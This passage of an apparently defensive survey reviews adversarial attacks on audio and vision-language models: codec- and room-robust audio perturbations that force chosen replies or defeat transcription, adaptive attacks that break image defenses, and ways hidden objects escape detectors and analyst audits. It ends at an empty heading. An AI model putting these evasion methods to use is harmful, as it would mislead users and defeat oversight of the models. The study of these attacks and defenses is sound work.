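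In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive audio compression by optimizing the perturbation in a neural codec's internal representation. They also compressed the audio by varying amounts during optimization. For comparison, they optimized an ordinary waveform attack with the same compression. They used both attacks to try to make Qwen2-Audio give a chosen reply to 50 spoken banking requests.

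| Compression | Codec-based attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kilobits per second | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kilobits per second | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kilobits per second | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits per second | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kilobits per second | 2% | 0% |

The codec-based attack placed 88 percent of its energy below 4,000 hertz, where codecs keep the most detail, compared with 70 percent for the waveform attack. The codec-based attack also worked on MP3 files, even though the researchers had trained it only with Opus, a codec common in messaging and internet calls.

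AAC compression almost completely stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio, but an attack on the newer Qwen2.5-Omni still succeeded 54 to 66 percent of the time. Heavier compression helped more consistently. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the banking attack succeeded 82 percent of the time without compression and 36 percent with Opus at 16 kilobits per second.

These attacks required the target model's weights, and perturbations made for one of the three models tested didn't work on the other two. In the comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the perturbation had about a quarter as much energy as the original recording. A listener would probably notice it, although the speech still scored as easy to understand on a standard software measure.

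### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

An attacker who plays a sound near a microphone also has to deal with echo. Sound reaches the microphone directly, then again after bouncing off walls and furniture. A reflection that travels 3.4 meters farther arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 measurements at 16,000 a second. If $h[k]$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $k$ measurements late, the microphone records

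$$y[n] = \sum_k h[k]\,x[n-k]$$

The list $h$, called the room's impulse response, acts as a filter that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. At 1,000 hertz, lengthening a reflection's path by 17 centimeters can turn an echo that reinforces the direct sound into one that partly cancels it. Ordinary speech usually remains intelligible, but *ClearMask* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations are so weak that echo easily disrupts them.

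Attackers can respond with expectation over transformation, using simulated rooms as the transformations. For $R$ rooms with impulse responses $h_1, \dots, h_R$, they look for one perturbation that works in all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{r=1}^{R} -\log p\big(t \mid h_r * (x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \max(F(\delta)-M,\,0) \rVert$$

The symbol $*$ stands for the filtering described above. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) used more than 700 simulated rooms with different positions for the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. The optimization also simulated the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, and shifted the audio in time. Protopopov, who works at the Russian company Kryptonite, played each attack ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it on a laptop. An attempt counted as a success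 only if Wav2Vec's transcript matched the target exactly.

| Simulated during optimization | Weight on concealment ($\lambda$) | Exact matches | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0% | 44% |
| Everything | 0.15 | 40% | 9% |
| Everything except device frequency range | 0.15 | 20% | 20% |
| Everything except time shifts | 0.15 | 10% | 24% |
| Everything except rooms | 0.15 | 0% | 87% |

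Without simulated rooms, hardly any of the target sentence came through. Ten playbacks are too few to rank the other two simulations.

The more concealed version of the attack worked better, although Protopopov had expected concealment to weaken the attack by making the perturbation quieter. This was probably because the more concealed version was optimized for much longer. The software increased $\lambda$ only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the version with $\lambda = 0.15$ took 11.5 hours to make, compared with one hour for the version without concealment. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise. The number of iterations grew so quickly with $\lambda$ that Protopopov gave up before reaching the intended value of 1.

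Sadasivan and colleagues played their "Hey Qwen" noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone, and got the attack to work without simulating rooms. It never worked without some simulated distortion, however. It succeeded 70 percent of the time when they removed random frequency bands during optimization, and 100 percent when they also added random noise. These rates seem to come from ten answers to a single recording, not ten playbacks. Changing the recording's sampling rate by 20 percent stopped the attack completely, as did compressing the recording with a neural codec.

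Distance weakens these attacks quickly. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tried to make eight audio-language models say one fixed phrase. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded in 66 to 84 percent of trials at 1 meter, 40 to 68 percent at 2 meters and 22 to 44 percent at 3 meters. *ALIF* (2024) attacked voice assistants without access to their weights. On Amazon's Echo, six of seven commands worked at 15 centimeters but only one at 2 meters. On Microsoft's Cortana, the number fell from seven to four. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which overlapped malicious speech with a user's voice, tested distances of up to 5 meters and also found that distance generally weakens the signal.

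Some tests of audio attacks are done at close range with little background noise. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) recorded attacks on speaker recognition in a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 30 centimeters from the microphone. A hidden microphone in an office or a car would pick up much more background noise and would often be farther from the loudspeaker.

As with images, ruining the output is easier than controlling it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the speech features that an encoder extracts from a recording, then used a neural network to turn them back into a voice. They played 100 sentences spoken by three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them on phones. The transcription software got 7 percent of words wrong for the normal recordings and 78 percent for the altered ones. In a separate test with ten volunteers,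 people transcribing altered recordings got only 5 percent of words wrong. An opponent could therefore send a voice message that the recipient understands but a keyword search of the transcript misses.

The low error rate for normal recordings shows that playback and recording alone did not cause the failure. But the phones faced the loudspeaker indoors, and Liao and colleagues don't name the transcription model they used in this test. It may have been Whisper-small, the OpenAI open model they had optimized against. When given to the models directly as files, the altered recordings caused error rates of 75 percent on Whisper-small, 53 percent on the larger Whisper, and about 40 percent on two models with other designs.

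### Intercepted calls and radio

Someone speaking on the phone or over the radio has much less control over what an intelligence service receives than someone who supplies a file. The voice goes through a codec or a noisy radio link, and the speaker doesn't know what equipment the service uses. A live conversation also leaves too little time to optimize a perturbation for each sentence. Liao and colleagues needed about 10 seconds of computing per utterance, and RAND's attack took about a minute for each second of speech, so both methods suit messages recorded in advance.

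An opponent could prepare a background noise that interferes with the transcription of live speech, whatever the speaker says. Sadasivan and colleagues used the weights of Qwen2-Audio to optimize such a noise on 100 clips, then tested it on 2,000. At up to 10 percent of the maximum amplitude, it raised the word error rate to 55 percent, compared with 21 percent for random noise of similar strength. At up to 1 percent, the rates were 28 and 21 percent, so optimizing a faint noise made little difference. The noise didn't make the model output any particular sentence.

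Abdullah and colleagues ran the test closest to telephone interception, using an attack that needs no gradients. They designed it for dissidents trying to evade government monitoring of phone calls. It removes weak components of the sound that transcription software relies on but people barely miss. In the example that gave the paper its title, software transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. The researchers sent altered speech over AT&T's cellular network to an iPhone and report that it still caused errors in transcription and speaker identification. When 61 people transcribed a conversation over the phone, the researchers found no significant difference in comprehension between altered and unaltered speech. The models are from 2019 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to mislead, but the test shows that a phone network doesn't necessarily undo a deliberate distortion.

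RAND's radio test was less informative. Zhang and colleagues sent ordinary and altered clips through a small software-controlled radio, and both arrived with too much static for the transcription software to work properly. The test therefore can't show whether the perturbation would survive a better link, but it does show that a poor link can defeat automatic transcription without any attack. The opponent's own listener may still understand the message, but so may a linguist who notices that the transcript is nonsense and plays the recording.

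These studies have measured gradient attacks on files, on files compressed with common codecs, and over a few meters indoors. None reports a gradient attack sent over a cellular network, or over a radio link clear enough for ordinary transcription. Roh and colleagues list internet calls as a possible route for their attack, but they tested only digital delivery, using Opus, MP3 and AAC and not the older telephone codec G.711. An intercepted call made in a room would combine echo, background noise and compression. Sadasivan and colleagues' recorded noise failed after neural compression, which suggests that this combination is considerably harder for an attack to survive than any one of them alone.

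## Hardened models, repeated looks and several sensors as defences

The most direct defense against adversarial inputs is to make them during training and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the most harmful version of each image within the perturbation budget:

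$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} J_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The software alternates between the two halves of this problem. It first runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that raises the loss, as an attacker would. It then holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Old perturbations stop working as the weights change, so the software must make new ones for every batch. This often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

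### Hardening the vision encoder

Because of that cost, researchers usually take an existing VLM and harden only its vision encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE that needs no labels or captions. It trains a new encoder $v$ to give an altered picture the same embedding that the original encoder $v_0$ gave the clean one:

$$\min_{v} \; \sum_{x} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \lVert v(x+\delta) - v_0(x) \rVert^2$$

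This training reverses the encoder-only attack, with an inner step that pushes the embedding away from its starting point and an outer step that pulls it back. The new encoder also stays close to the old one on clean pictures, so a developer can swap it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. The training took about 0.2 percent of the computation OpenAI used to train CLIP. With a budget of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on general questions under attack rose from 0 to 30.5 percent, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 74.5 to 68.3 percent.

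*Double Visual Defense* used adversarial training in two stages. The first stage trained its encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on about a billion web images, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The second stage trained the whole of LLaVA on altered pictures. The table gives accuracy on general questions in the paper's tests.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
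|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE encoder | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP encoder | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP encoder, whole model hardened | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔCLIP is larger than the other two encoders and was trained on more data, which probably explains its good score on clean images. Size alone is unlikely to explain the scores under attack, since the undefended encoder scores almost zero when attacked.

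The researchers also tried to force six chosen sentences out of each model, using ten pictures per sentence. At 4/255 this always worked on the undefended model and never on the hardened ones. At 16/255, the budget in most of the tests on commercial models, it worked 65 percent of the time with the FARE encoder, but only twice in 60 attempts on the fully hardened model. *Robust CLIP* had said that such attacks on users were "no longer possible", which evidently holds only for small budgets. At 16/255 even the fully hardened model described pictures less accurately, and for two of the six sentences its caption scores were 42 and 52, compared with about 109 on clean pictures.

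Methods that need less compute have improved little since 2024. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFT, which uses captions as well as the original embeddings to guide training. LLaVA with the DAFT encoder averaged 47.5 percent on clean pictures and 24.5 percent on pictures attacked at 4/255 across four question sets. The undefended model averaged 55.3 and 0.4 percent, and FARE, retrained on the same pictures as DAFT, averaged 48.1 and 23.6 percent. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports averages of 56.07 percent clean and 33.62 percent attacked over 14 classification sets, but with an attack budget of only 1/255.

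### What hardening does to satellite images

These averages hide a serious problem for intelligence work. Both *Double Visual Defense* and the DAFT paper tested their encoders on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten types of land cover, and on sorting photographs of aircraft by type. The attacks in the table used a budget of 4/255. The DAFT row comes from that paper's own test, which used different samples.

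| Encoder | Satellite, clean | Satellite, attacked | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 18.2% | 11.1% | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 37.8% | 5.0% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| DAFT | 16.3% | 4.4% | 24.1% | 2.8% |

Random guessing among ten types of land cover would be right 10 percent of the time. The hardened encoders therefore lost much of their ability to read satellite images and gained almost no protection in return. In the DAFT paper's test, the retrained FARE scored 10.1 percent on clean satellite images, no better than guessing. (The attacked scores on this set are rough. FARE did better at 4/255 than at 2/255, although any perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.)

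The likely reason is that the FARE and DAFT encoders were hardened on everyday photographs and lost features that matter only for other kinds of picture. DAFT also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 45.3 to 25.2 percent, which would be a serious loss for an analyst who needs to read tail numbers. ΔCLIP avoided most of that loss and did well on aircraft, so the damage isn't inevitable. An agency would probably have to harden an encoder on its own overhead imagery, which none of these studies tried.

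Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the model was trained on. In the radar experiments, training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against simulated reflectors.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defense

Some defenses, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, appear to work only because researchers tested them with an unsuitable attack. Ensemble Everything Everywhere needs no adversarial training. It shrinks each picture to several sizes, adds random noise, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a voting rule designed to ignore outliers.

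Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the noise and the voting rule masked the gradients. Misleading pictures still existed close to the originals, but the gradient no longer pointed toward them. The researchers therefore built a private copy of the model that took a plain average of the predictions, made their pictures on the copy, and tested them on the real model. To handle the noise, they again used expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over many random draws. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 tiny CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8/255.

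| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Standard test suite (AutoAttack) | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Made on the copy with plain averaging | 32.6% |
| Also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The researchers used only known techniques, adjusting them to the defense as an opponent who learned how it worked would do. They write that all defenses of this kind have eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. A hardened encoder has an advantage here because it runs as an ordinary network, with no added noise or voting rule to interfere with the attack.

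Attacks also need checking for errors. The first version of a paper attacking multi-resolution self-ensembles had a bug that let perturbations exceed the budget, and accuracy appeared to fall almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the perturbations exceeded the limit by up to 20 times. It accepts that the defense is vulnerable to a correct attack but argues that some real robustness remains, and adds that many of the successful perturbations also make people see the wrong object.

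Several newer defenses avoid retraining by adjusting the picture or its embedding when the model receives it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) adds a "counterattack" perturbation to each incoming picture. The paper acknowledges that attackers have beaten earlier defenses of this type by designing attacks for them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that the counterattack gave limited protection against a strong 100-step attack. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the embedding directly, reports some robustness even when the attacker knows about the correction.

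Zhang and colleagues at RAND advise running separate models on the same image at several scales and combining their predictions, because a printed patch is unlikely to work at every scale. This is sensible against a patch on a truck, since the attacker can't choose how many pixels it will cover. It is less reassuring for files the attacker supplies, because the attacker controls every pixel and can optimize for all the scales at once, as the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere did.

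### Thirty looks a second

A moving vehicle gives the defender many chances to detect it. RAND's report imagines a patch that works 99 percent of the time and a camera that records 30 frames a second. The detector is then right in 1 frame out of 100, so the average wait for a correct detection is

$$\frac{1}{30 \times (1 - 0.99)} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clever software could build an accurate track of the vehicle from these detections, provided, as they say in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. That is doubtful, because the vehicle, the light and the viewing angle hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. RAND's own drone test also suggests that errors are correlated, since whether a patch worked depended heavily on altitude, which changes slowly.

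Suppose instead that each result lasts 3 seconds before conditions change enough to produce a new one. The patch still works in 99 percent of frames, but the average wait for a correct detection is now about 100 periods, or 5 minutes. In a 30-second clip, the chance of at least one correct detection falls from over 99.9 percent to about 10 percent. If the patch works from one direction and the drone always views it from that direction, extra frames do not improve the chance of detection.

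Isolated detections are also hard to use even if the frames are independent, because a single box that appears for a thirtieth of a second looks like a false alarm. If the software waits for three detections in five consecutive frames before it starts a track, any given five frames have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of qualifying. Persistent errors help the defender in this one respect, because a correct result would then last for 90 frames in a row and be hard to mistake for noise.

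A VLM would probably get fewer looks than a detector, because it needs more computation per frame. At one frame a second, the average wait is 100 seconds even with no correlation between frames. A defender gains more from looks that differ, such as those from a second drone on the other side of the road or a satellite pass at another time of day.

### Voting among three sensors

RAND's scenario uses a camera, a radar and a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues describe a majority vote as the most basic way to combine such sensors, and warn that it may not be good enough. Suppose that each sensor misses a real target 30 percent of the time and that the misses are independent. The vote fails if two or three sensors miss:

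$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The majority therefore misses 21.6 percent of targets, somewhat better than one sensor alone. Now suppose an attack raises the miss rate of two sensors to 90 percent and leaves the third at 30 percent. The vote fails if both attacked sensors miss, or if one of them misses together with the third:

$$0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.864$$

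The majority now misses 86.4 percent of targets, although one working sensor would miss only 30 percent by itself. A rule that raises an alert when any one sensor detects something does much better:

| Situation | Majority vote misses | Any-one rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| One sensor attacked | 46.8% | 8.1% |
| Two sensors attacked | 86.4% | 24.3% |

The any-one rule gives more false alarms than a majority vote. If each of three sensors independently reports a target in 1 percent of empty scenes, then over a million empty scenes the majority vote gives about 300 false alarms and the any-one rule about 29,700. The any-one rule also makes it easier to fake a target, since a decoy has to fool only one sensor. A defender might reserve the rule for a few valuable targets, or send another sensor to check when the first ones disagree.

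These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which may not be true even without an attack. A shed may hide a vehicle from both the camera and the radar. If all three sensors always miss the same 30 percent of targets, both rules miss 30 percent.

### How fusion failed in Tempe

RAND illustrates the problem with a car crash that involved no attack. On March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a road lit by street lights, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

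The car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to RAND, which draws on the NTSB's report, the system gave each detected object a label such as vehicle, bicycle or "other" and used the object's past positions to predict its path. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded those positions, and it assumed that anything labeled "other" was standing still. In the last 5.6 seconds, Herzberg's label changed at least six times. The sensors had detected something in the road, but the system never kept enough past positions to predict that the object would cross the car's path.

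Zhang and colleagues infer that the system relied on individual sensors as detections appeared instead of fusing their data. KPBS (2019), a San Diego public broadcaster, quotes the NTSB as saying the car had "a fusion" of the three sensor systems. Both descriptions can be right, since a system can feed data from three sensors into one process that combines it badly. A majority vote among the sensor systems would not have helped, because by RAND's count two of the three failed to detect the pedestrian correctly.

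Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. RAND writes that, according to the NTSB, the new version would have prevented the collision. Fortune (2019) attributes this estimate to Uber, which told investigators that the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Bad tracking was one of several causes. Fortune reports that the safety driver was watching a video, and KPBS reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

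RAND recommends that a fusion system keep a running model of the objects in a scene and match each new detection to them, whatever its label. This matters because an attack could defeat a tracker like Uber's without hiding an object, just by making the object's label switch between truck, shed and "other". A VLM might cause the same problem without an attack, by calling one vehicle a truck in one frame and a van in the next.

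### One patch for two kinds of camera

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D-printed object designed to deceive a self-driving car's camera and lidar together. Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore overstated the case when they wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and that several types together would probably defeat them.

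CFGPatch, published in May 2026, applies the idea to vision-language models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, give a patch one shape that appears in both the visible and the infrared image, and a separate texture for each. The attack searches for the shape $g$ and the textures $a_{\text{vis}}$ and $a_{\text{ir}}$ that work in both images. In simplified form, it tries to improve whichever half is doing worse:

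$$\min_{g,\, a_{\text{vis}},\, a_{\text{ir}}} \; \max\big(\ell_{\text{vis}}(g, a_{\text{vis}}),\; \ell_{\text{ir}}(g, a_{\text{ir}})\big)$$

Each loss $\ell$ is low when the model scores a wrong label higher than the right one. The researchers tested 300 everyday photographs, each paired with an infrared version, and counted an attack as successful only if the model labeled both images correctly before the attack and both incorrectly afterward.

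| Encoder | Visible fooled | Infrared fooled | Both fooled | Both fooled, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 69.5% | 84.5% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 80.4% | 92.4% | 77.2% | 36.1% |
| Meta-CLIP | 72.6% | 80.7% | 68.3% | 25.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 77.3% | 79.8% | 73.9% | 27.1% |

The assumption of independence can fail badly. If the visible and infrared failures on OpenAI's CLIP were independent, both would happen in about 59 percent of pairs. But when the attack fooled the visible image, it almost always fooled the infrared one too, so a vote that counted the two cameras separately would count nearly the same error twice.

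The test favors the attacker in several ways, though. The researchers made the infrared images by converting the photographs, so the two images in a pair had more in common than a real photograph and thermal recording would. They also didn't test a plain patch of the same size, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the object. A version of the attack that used a simple random search succeeded on both images 54 to 65 percent of the time, so careful optimization added only 9 to 13 percentage points. Full VLMs were more resistant, with caption scores falling by 8 to 15 points on visible images and 13 to 20 on infrared ones.

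CFGPatch is also purely digital. A physical version would need one surface with a chosen color pattern and a separate heat pattern. Researchers have attempted this with clothing at short range. Chengyin Hu and Jiahuan Long, who co-wrote the five infrared papers described earlier, also co-wrote this one, so it does not independently confirm their other results.

RAND's own example still holds, because a printed patch would not fool a radar or a radio receiver, and CFGPatch targets neither. But a drone with a visible and a thermal camera offers less protection than one might expect from two sensors, because both form images of the same surfaces from the same direction.

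### Models held in reserve

An agency can also keep spare models to swap in if its model is stolen, a defense that RAND calls shelving. RAND's test on tiny images showed that splitting the training data to build the spares makes each one easier to attack.

Compared with a single model trained on all the data, the spares were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate under attack if the single model's weights had leaked, but 6 to 8 points less accurate if they had not. By these figures, keeping spares is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is above roughly 60 to 80 percent and the owner notices the leak. Zhang and colleagues also consider it worthwhile only when theft is very likely.

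They also tried scrambling the pixels of every picture in a secret order before the model received it. Attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy dropped by 20 percent. The protection depends on keeping the order secret, because an attacker who learned it could apply the same shuffle and calculate gradients through it.

An agency that buys its VLMs could keep a second supplier's model in reserve without splitting any data. That would help against an attack that depends on one model's exact weights, such as one that forces the model to output a particular sentence. It would help less against images made with several surrogate models, since the best of those attacks misled all six commercial models from three companies in its main test.

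## Human analysts as a check on misled models

Even if a perturbation misleads every model an agency owns, a person who opens the image can still see the aircraft in it. Whether this protects the agency depends first on what analysts receive.

The defender is best placed when the analyst can see the original image beside the model's answer. If the model says an apron is empty when the image shows two fighters on it, the analyst can spot the error by looking at the image. The analyst can still miss it by barely glancing at the image or trusting the model too much.

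An analyst who receives only the model's description has much less information for detecting an attack. A false description might conflict with an earlier report, but if it is plausible, the analyst may see no other sign of the attack, and any follow-up questions go to the same misled model.

If the software raises no alert, the image goes into the archive without an analyst seeing it, so the analyst's skill makes no difference.

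Attaching the image to every description is easy, but it takes far more work to have people open images when nothing in the software's output gives them a reason to.

### Why reviewing alerts misses hidden objects

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 images, 100 of which show a missile launcher. It finds 90 of the launchers and raises 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers who never make a mistake check the 1,090 alerts, keep the 90 launchers and reject the 1,000 false alarms.

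If an opponent makes the detector report 50 more launchers that don't exist, the reviewers reject those too and lose only some time. If the opponent hides 50 of the 90 real launchers, the reviewers receive 1,040 alerts instead of 1,090 and keep 40. They have still judged every alert correctly, so their record doesn't reveal the problem. The number of alerts has fallen by less than 5 percent, which a cloudy week could also explain.

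Objects that a model invents do more harm when there are many of them. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), a US Air Force report on radar images, describes an earlier experiment in which people picked out the right target 67 percent of the time without help. They succeeded 90 percent of the time with software that marked one false target per image, but only 67 percent of the time when it marked three.

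### Opening some images at random

To find hidden objects, somebody has to check images that the software did not flag. Zhang and colleagues at RAND write that how long a defender takes to notice an attack varies widely, depending on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical warnings.

Suppose an opponent has hidden 50 objects, each in a different image, and analysts open 1 percent of the unflagged images at random. Each hidden object has a 99 percent chance of staying unopened, so the chance that the analysts open at least one of the 50 images is

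$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

or 39.5 percent. In an archive of a million unflagged images, they would open 10,000 and come across half a hidden object on average. The table shows how the odds change with the audit.

| Audit | Chance of seeing at least one hidden object |
|---|---|
| 1% of images, at random | 39.5% |
| 2% of images | 63.6% |
| 5% of images | 92.3% |
| 1% a day for a week, with 50 new images of hidden objects each day | 97.0% |
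| The same effort as 1%, spent on the tenth of the archive that holds 40 of the 50 objects | 98.5% |
| 1% of images, but analysts overlook 3 objects in 10 | 29.6% |

Choosing the images well is the easiest improvement, since analysts usually know which airfields and depots matter most. An opponent can guess these sites too, so some checks should stay random. The calculation also assumes that the objects are spread across many images. If all 50 are aircraft on one apron and appear in a single image, the chance that an analyst opens it is only 1 percent.

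The last row of the table may be optimistic, because analysts in this example would open 20,000 images for every hidden object, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Naval sonar operators have a similar problem. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, they often inspect entire datasets that contain no threat.

Finding one object the detector missed doesn't prove an attack either, because detectors miss things anyway. The detector in the first example missed 10 launchers in 100 before anyone interfered with it. Auditors therefore need to know the detector's normal miss rate to tell when misses are unusually frequent or concentrated in one place.

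### Whether people overrule the software

An analyst may defer to the model even with the image on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it in a military setting with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

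Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 percent for people who had a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Few participants were near the top of that scale, so the 16 percent figure is uncertain.

Changing an answer could be the right choice, since about half of the advice was correct. Participants had got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to doubt their own judgment. A trained analyst looking at a familiar airfield would have less reason to do so.

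In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The number of trials suggests that these percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. When only wrong advice was counted and the results were adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

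Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. Cadets are also not yet officers, let alone imagery analysts.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. Testing is usually a good reason to trust a model more, but ordinary tests don't measure how it performs on inputs that someone has prepared to fool it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A model that is right about every airfield except one would therefore be especially likely to mislead its users.

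Teaching analysts to distrust software in general would create other errors. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew of the USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Software can also be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths.

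### When the software flags nothing

The aircraft experiments provide little evidence about hidden objects. An opponent who hides an object relies on errors of omission (failing to act because the software raised no alarm). People in the experiments could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could measure errors of commission (acting on bad advice) but not errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

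See and colleagues' own radar experiment comes closer. Twelve people looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 synthetic aperture radar images, once without help and once with four boxes that marked possible targets. In a third of the images, all four boxes were in the wrong place.

Overall, the boxes made people more confident but no more accurate. When all four were wrong, people did worse than with no boxes. An attacker would create roughly this situation by hiding a launcher from a detector that still marks other things in the scene.

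None of the twelve participants had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in similar experiments. They knew that every image contained a launcher, which gave them a reason to keep looking when the boxes seemed wrong. Analysts usually can't be sure that an image contains a target and might stop looking sooner, so a misled detector could do more harm in practice.

Radiologists do similar work, searching images for rare and faint signs of disease, increasingly with software that marks suspicious areas. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists in an eye-tracking study handled false alarms well. But it warns that radiologists may search less thoroughly when AI flags nothing, so a "clean" result may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer.

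How the software presents its results also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people relied too heavily on computer cues. A different way of presenting the cues cut missed cancers from 32 to 21 percent without adding false alarms. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may account for some of the drop.

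### Whether a perturbation affects people too

Analysts could also fail as a check if the perturbation misled them directly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that perturbations sway people, but only slightly.

In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph. If the photograph showed an omelet, the researchers might alter one copy so that neural networks would label it a cat, and the other so that they would label it a truck. Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, taking as long as they wanted. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, participants chose the copy the attack favored 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it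 85.3 percent of the time.

The effect on people grew with the perturbation budget. But even at 16 steps, the budget used in most of the attacks on commercial models, people made few errors when asked what a picture showed. An analyst who looks carefully at an airfield is therefore very unlikely to miss a fighter because of a perturbation.

Adversarial perturbations may mislead people who only glance at an image. In another experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly, with perturbations of up to 32 steps. Their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the perturbation was flipped upside down, which keeps its strength but removes most of its effect on neural networks. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong perturbation may have covered useful details.

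Analysts could better check a model if they could tell by looking which pictures are likely to mislead it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concluded that people can anticipate how a machine will label adversarial pictures and might help defend against them. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of pictures and the answer options. This second result makes it doubtful that analysts could reliably identify misleading pictures by eye.

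### Whether people notice the tampering

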